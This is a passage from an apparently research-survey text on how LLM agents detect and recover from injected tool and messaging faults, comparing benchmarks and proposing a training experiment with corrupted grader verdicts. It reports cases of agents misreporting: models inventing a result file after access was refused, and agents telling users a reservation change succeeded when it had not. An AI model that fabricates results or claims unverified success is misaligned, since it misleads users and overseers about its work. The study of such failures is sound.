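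Another language model, which didn't know whether a trial contained a fault, judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3 percent of trials with an error message and 58.8 percent of those with a wrong value. But they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of fault-free trials, partly because the simulated services produce errors of their own. If such reports occur at the same rate whether or not there is an injected fault, the share of faults that agents really notice is

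$$\frac{0.913-0.268}{1-0.268}\approx 0.88 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.588-0.268}{1-0.268}\approx 0.44$$

By this estimate, agents notice a wrong value half as often as an explicit error. Models with a separate reasoning phase did slightly worse than their counterparts without one. Their rate of noticing faults was 9.3 points lower, but they changed their plan 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally well.

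The missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced the share of runs ending in the same state as a fault-free run, which fell to 39.9 percent. The effect of wrong values, the silent fault, was within the normal variation between runs.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *When Tools Fail*, using their benchmark ToolMaze. It has 400 tasks in which the output of one tool usually feeds the next. A fault is either an explicit error or a well-formed result with wrong content, such as a negative stock count. Each fault is also either temporary, so a second call works, or permanent, so the agent has to use an equivalent tool or stop if there is none. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. "With warning" means the prompt prepared the model for tool failures.

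| Model | No fault | Error, temporary | Error, permanent | Wrong content, temporary | Wrong content, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with warning | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
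| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Calling the tool again fixes both temporary faults. Claude solved 49 percent of tasks when the tool reported an error but only 5.8 percent when it returned wrong content. Most of this gap must come from Claude failing to notice the wrong content, because fixing it took no extra skill.

The two benchmarks probably show different amounts of damage because their tasks depend on the wrong value to different degrees. In ToolMaze, the agent needs the value to reach the answer. In Kraishan's tasks, the value matters only if a later action depends on it. The score there also covers only the state of the simulated services, so an agent that told the user a wrong price but changed nothing in the database would still count as recovered. Variation between runs could also hide a small effect.

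A warning in the prompt helped a great deal in ToolMaze. Kraishan found that asking the agent to check each result didn't improve detection, but tried this with only one pair of models. The wrong content may have been easier to recognise in ToolMaze, since a negative stock count is impossible but a price that is 30 percent too high can look plausible.

In *AgentCheck* (2026), all five agents did worst in the category of stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty data. The best agent, based on DeepSeek, scored 29 of 40 points there and 76 of 80 on everything else. The one based on Llama scored 13 of 40 and 64 of 80. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three agents gave that figure as current, although the result included the year. The other two read the year and looked for a newer figure.

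Iannillo and colleagues don't report separate scores for loud and silent faults, but their logs show that agents encountered an average of 4.2 faults in runs with a permanent explicit error and 7.5 in runs with permanently wrong output. Agents apparently kept using tools whose calls seemed to succeed. The wrong output wasn't very subtle, since the software replaced about a third of the words with random ones.

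### How the error message reaches the model

An explicit error helps only if the agent responds correctly. The agent should retry after a dropped connection, correct the call after an invalid argument, and tell the user when access is refused. Woo and colleagues tested whether this choice depends on where the error appears in the conversation. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and kept the error and its accompanying advice the same in each position.

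An error usually appears as the output of the failed tool. With this arrangement, five of the first six models repeated the call after at most 37 percent of temporary errors. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, the same five models responded correctly almost every time.

Removing the failed call caused a different problem in Llama models. After an error that no retry could fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped 95 percent of the time with the usual arrangement, but only 2 percent of the time with the failed call removed. When Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the conversation and added the note in a new user message, it stopped every time.

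This last arrangement raised the success rate on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones, but made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. Woo and colleagues also tried it with a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the usual arrangement, Qwen3-8B invented a result file in two of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three of six. Neither model invented one in its six runs with the new arrangement.

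The agent framework also affects how agents respond to faults. In the MCP study, agents in one framework switched to a different tool after 68 percent of failed calls. The same models in OpenAI's framework switched after 33 percent and stopped using tools after 49 percent. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and its framework. Even if an environment reports every fault explicitly, an agent may not be able to learn the right response if the framework presents the report badly.

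### Repeating an action that may already have happened

An agent that updates a support ticket and gets no reply can't tell whether the update went through, just like an agent whose payment call times out. Retrying may record the update twice, but assuming success may leave it unrecorded.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) compares several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. The fullest version gives every action a permanent identifier, and the target ignores a request whose identifier it has already processed. The action is therefore idempotent: sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. This version also keeps a log and, after a crash, queries the target to find out what happened, a step called reconciliation.

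In 200 tests with a crash or a repeated request, each of three simpler versions repeated the action 117 times, and the full version never did. When Xu switched off only reconciliation, there were still no duplicates, but after each of 100 crashes the software couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. Preventing duplicates and finding out what happened are separate problems, and an agent must solve both before it can report truthfully to the user.

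The full version had about a seventh of the throughput of the simplest one. It also marked an action as complete only if a record was stored, so 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved when Xu made record writes fail. All the tests replayed 96 stored model responses, so they measured the software's behaviour, not an agent's decisions.

Tests of agents rarely include uncertainty about whether a timed-out action went through, and *Bench2Robust* leaves it out. To test whether an agent has learned to be careful, a benchmark would need timeouts that look the same but sometimes occur after the action has gone through, and it would have to penalise duplicate actions as well as unfinished ones.

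### Silent failures between agents

When several agents work together, they act on each other's output. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into the messages between agents on 100 tasks, including web shopping and software repair. The study used three models and more than 29,000 runs. A failure counted as silent if the work continued with no immediate sign of trouble and the task later failed.

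| Fault in the message | Share of resulting failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content is missing | 76.2% |
| The content is wrong | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | 10.0% |
| A request for work never arrives | 2.3% |
| The evidence for the final decision never arrives | 0% |
| The message misses its deadline | 0% |

The faults differed much more in how visible they were than in how much damage they did. Tasks failed in 73.4 percent of runs with a missed deadline and 85.5 percent of runs with partial content. Visible faults were almost as harmful as hidden ones because the agents usually had no other way to get the missing information.

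The arrangement of the agents made more difference than the choice of model. In one layout, a worker sent its evidence both to a checking agent and directly to the agent that made the final decision. These teams succeeded in 53 percent of faulty runs, compared with about 3 percent in the two layouts without the direct link. The researchers injected faults on the path through the checker and left the direct copy intact, so the result shows the value of a second source that the fault can't reach. According to Everitt and colleagues' theory, an agent whose rewards may be corrupt also needs such a source.

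Some of the recorded failures were less serious than they sound. One run was counted as a failure because its evidence was incomplete, even though its final answer was correct. Which fault was worse also depended on the kind of task. Wrong content caused 99.6 percent of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1 percent of software repairs in the layout with the direct link. Partial content caused 53 percent of the shopping tasks and all the software repairs to fail.

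### When a test does not show what it claims

In the MCP study, 55 of the 450 runs with the fault mix contained no fault. The agent called no tools in 29 of them, and in the other 26 the software had chosen an intermittent fault that never occurred. Excluding these runs raises the average fall in the score from 60 to 67 percent.

Leaving such runs out can introduce its own bias, because the agent's behaviour partly decides which runs remain. Kraishan's missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults occurred in only 71 and 74 percent of their trials, because the agent had to call a particular tool to trigger them. Kraishan excluded the trials where the fault didn't occur, but kept all trials in the fault-free comparison. Part of the drop after a missing tool may therefore come from differences between runs that use the tool and runs that don't.

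The faults in *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reached the agent in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. But researchers often want to show that an agent relied on false information despite evidence against it, which requires the agent to have seen the evidence before it used the information.

In one test, an agent had to change an airline reservation. The tool reported success but changed nothing, which the agent could have discovered by opening the reservation again. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent went on to treat the change as made. It had already seen the unchanged reservation in 17 of those runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never looked in 57. The fault clearly misled the agent in all 101 runs, but only 17 of them can support the claim that it ignored contrary evidence.

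The models differed mainly in whether they checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna opened it before making any claim in all 29 runs and was misled once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never opened it in 30 runs and was misled every time. In a related experiment, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation back. Runs with such a check fell from 61 to 18 of 115, and misled runs rose from 76 to 115.

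Results from another fault support the stronger claim. He and colleagues changed the return date of a round trip so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same tool output. The agents could see the contradiction from the start, yet they relied on the false date in all 149 runs. Checking more often would not help an agent that overlooks a contradiction within a single result.

A test's result can also depend on when it checks the agent's claims. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation too late, 26 no longer maintained the false claim at the end. A test that checks only the last message would count these 26 as successes, although the user may already have acted on the false claim.

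Automatic judges make these distinctions harder to measure. He and colleagues tested several on 120 runs that people had reviewed. One of the better judges was right only 51 percent of the time about the exact step at which the agent first relied on the fault. It also marked the agent as misled in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had not relied on the fault.

A perfect detection rate can be equally misleading. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector for agents that extract data from technical datasheets caught every planted silent failure, including 32 of 32 with GPT-5.1. The planted faults withheld the same tools whose absence the detector looks for, so detection was guaranteed. The detector would have passed an agent that used every tool on the wrong document.

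Failures in the test software can also look like failures of the agent. When Woo and colleagues ran Kraishan's tasks on three other programs for serving models, 120 to 137 runs on each ended in errors. All of these runs used Llama-3.1-8B, and they failed because the programs couldn't read the model's tool calls or rejected its conversation history. On that model, the researchers' own program did much better than the other three even with the recovery method switched off, so the method can't explain the difference.

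### From coping with a fault to learning from one

All of these tests measure how a trained agent handles faults. The model's weights don't change during the test, so the results can't show how the same faults would have affected its training. An agent that trusts wrong prices might have trained only with reliable tools, or with tools that returned default values without reporting an error. It might also have learned the habit before reinforcement learning began.

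A fault can harm a trained agent but help one that is still learning. Misleading tool output confuses a trained agent, but Chen, Cai and colleagues included it in a mixture of faults that made agents more robust when those faults affected only some of the training attempts. A grader that gives wrong verdicts has no effect on an agent after training, because there is no longer a grader. Chaos tests therefore give no information about some of the faults that matter most in training.

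Researchers could find out which faults corrupt learning most by training copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same algorithm and number of updates. The groups of copies would differ only in one class of fault.

| Group | What happens in an affected attempt | What the trainer records |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | The true verdict |
| Crash, masked | The sandbox stops | Nothing, and the attempt is left out |
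| Crash, scored | The sandbox stops | 0 |
| Omission | One tool output arrives empty | The true verdict |
| Timing | A tool returns an outdated result | The true verdict |
| Value, in a tool | A tool returns a plausible wrong result | The true verdict |
| Value, in the grader | Nothing | The opposite verdict |

The faults should affect the same share of attempts in every group, perhaps 10 percent. An equal rate per tool call would cause more faults in groups whose agents make longer attempts. The researchers would need to log every fault that reached the agent or the trainer, because automatic retries could remove some injected faults unnoticed.

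After training, all groups work in the same fault-free environment. If $\bar S_0$ is the control group's average score and $\bar S_f$ that of the group with fault $f$, the damage is

$$D_f = \bar S_0 - \bar S_f$$

An agent's habits could change without affecting its score, so the researchers would also count how often agents run the full test suite, retry a failed call or check a suspicious value. A second test with faults present would show whether a group's lower score came with greater robustness.

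Each faulty group also needs a second version with the same number of faults, concentrated on attempts that show a particular useful behaviour, such as running the full test suite. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the damage comes from the fault itself and how much from its correlation with the agent's behaviour. In theory, this correlation determines whether a fault slows learning or redirects it.

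Cost is the main obstacle. If final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs per group needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point loss takes about nine runs per group. The seven groups in the table would need 63 training runs, and the second versions of the six faulty groups would need another 54. Published experiments cover only parts of this design. For example, Gou and Lu tested many faults in small control tasks, and Wu and colleagues tested a single type of error in travel planning. A first attempt with language-model agents could look only for losses of 4 points or more, which would take about three runs per group.
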